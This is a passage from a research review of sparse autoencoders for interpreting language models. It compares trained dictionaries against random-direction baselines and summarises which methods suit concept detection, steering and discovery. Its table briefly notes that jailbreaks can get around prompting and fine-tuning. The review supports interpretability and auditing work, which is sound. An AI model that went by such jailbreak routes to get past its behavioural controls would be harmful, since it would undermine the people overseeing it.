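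The near-random directions could also learn more than their name suggests. A direction of length 1 with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of length 0.6. If this component points towards a real concept, the direction's similarity to that concept can be about 0.6, whereas two random directions in this layer's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. This does not fully explain the result, though. When the researchers required a similarity of 0.95, which limits the learned component to 0.31, the editing score fell only to 0.681 and the detection score to 0.637.

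Trained dictionaries still did better overall. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons across three layers of two language models. They were significantly better at detection with one atom in 21 of them and at editing in 20. Shi and colleagues add that tests of controlling a specific behaviour with a few atoms can distinguish trained dictionaries from random ones.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic activations built from 3,200 known concepts, some much more common than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the concepts, even though they explained about 71 percent of the variance. The fourth recovered 43 percent. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common. If SAEs trained on real activations behave the same way, they will often miss rare concepts, which may be what an auditor is looking for.

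These results weaken earlier claims, based on atoms being easy to describe or good at detection, that a dictionary has found a network's own concepts. Comparisons of SAEs on benchmarks such as SAEBench need to include a random dictionary to show how much of a score comes from training. The results of Wu and Kantamneni are less affected because they measure whether atoms perform a task better than other methods, whatever the atoms represent. Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of current tests rather than a final judgment on SAEs.

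Positive results need the same control. The hypothesis-generation method beat a version without an SAE, but a dictionary with random directions would be a stricter comparison. Jørgensen and Hansen's selection needs that comparison too, because a dictionary of 131,000 atoms offers many chances for a good match.

On present evidence, the choice of method depends mainly on whether the user can name the concept:

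| Job | Better method | Evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a named concept | A direction fitted to labelled examples | Wu and colleagues: 0.94 for fitted directions, 0.70 for atoms chosen by label. Kantamneni and colleagues: no consistent gain from atoms on 113 tasks | The direction may respond to something else the examples share |
| Changing behaviour through a named concept | Prompting, then fine-tuning | Wu and colleagues: 0.894 for prompting, 0.165 for atoms. Jørgensen and Hansen: selected atoms come close to LoRA | Jailbreaks can get around prompts and fine-tuning; strong steering makes answers less relevant |
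| Finding concepts nobody specified | A dictionary, followed by tests on new data | Peng and colleagues: more significant and more helpful hypotheses than other methods | Chance findings, wrong labels and missing rare concepts |
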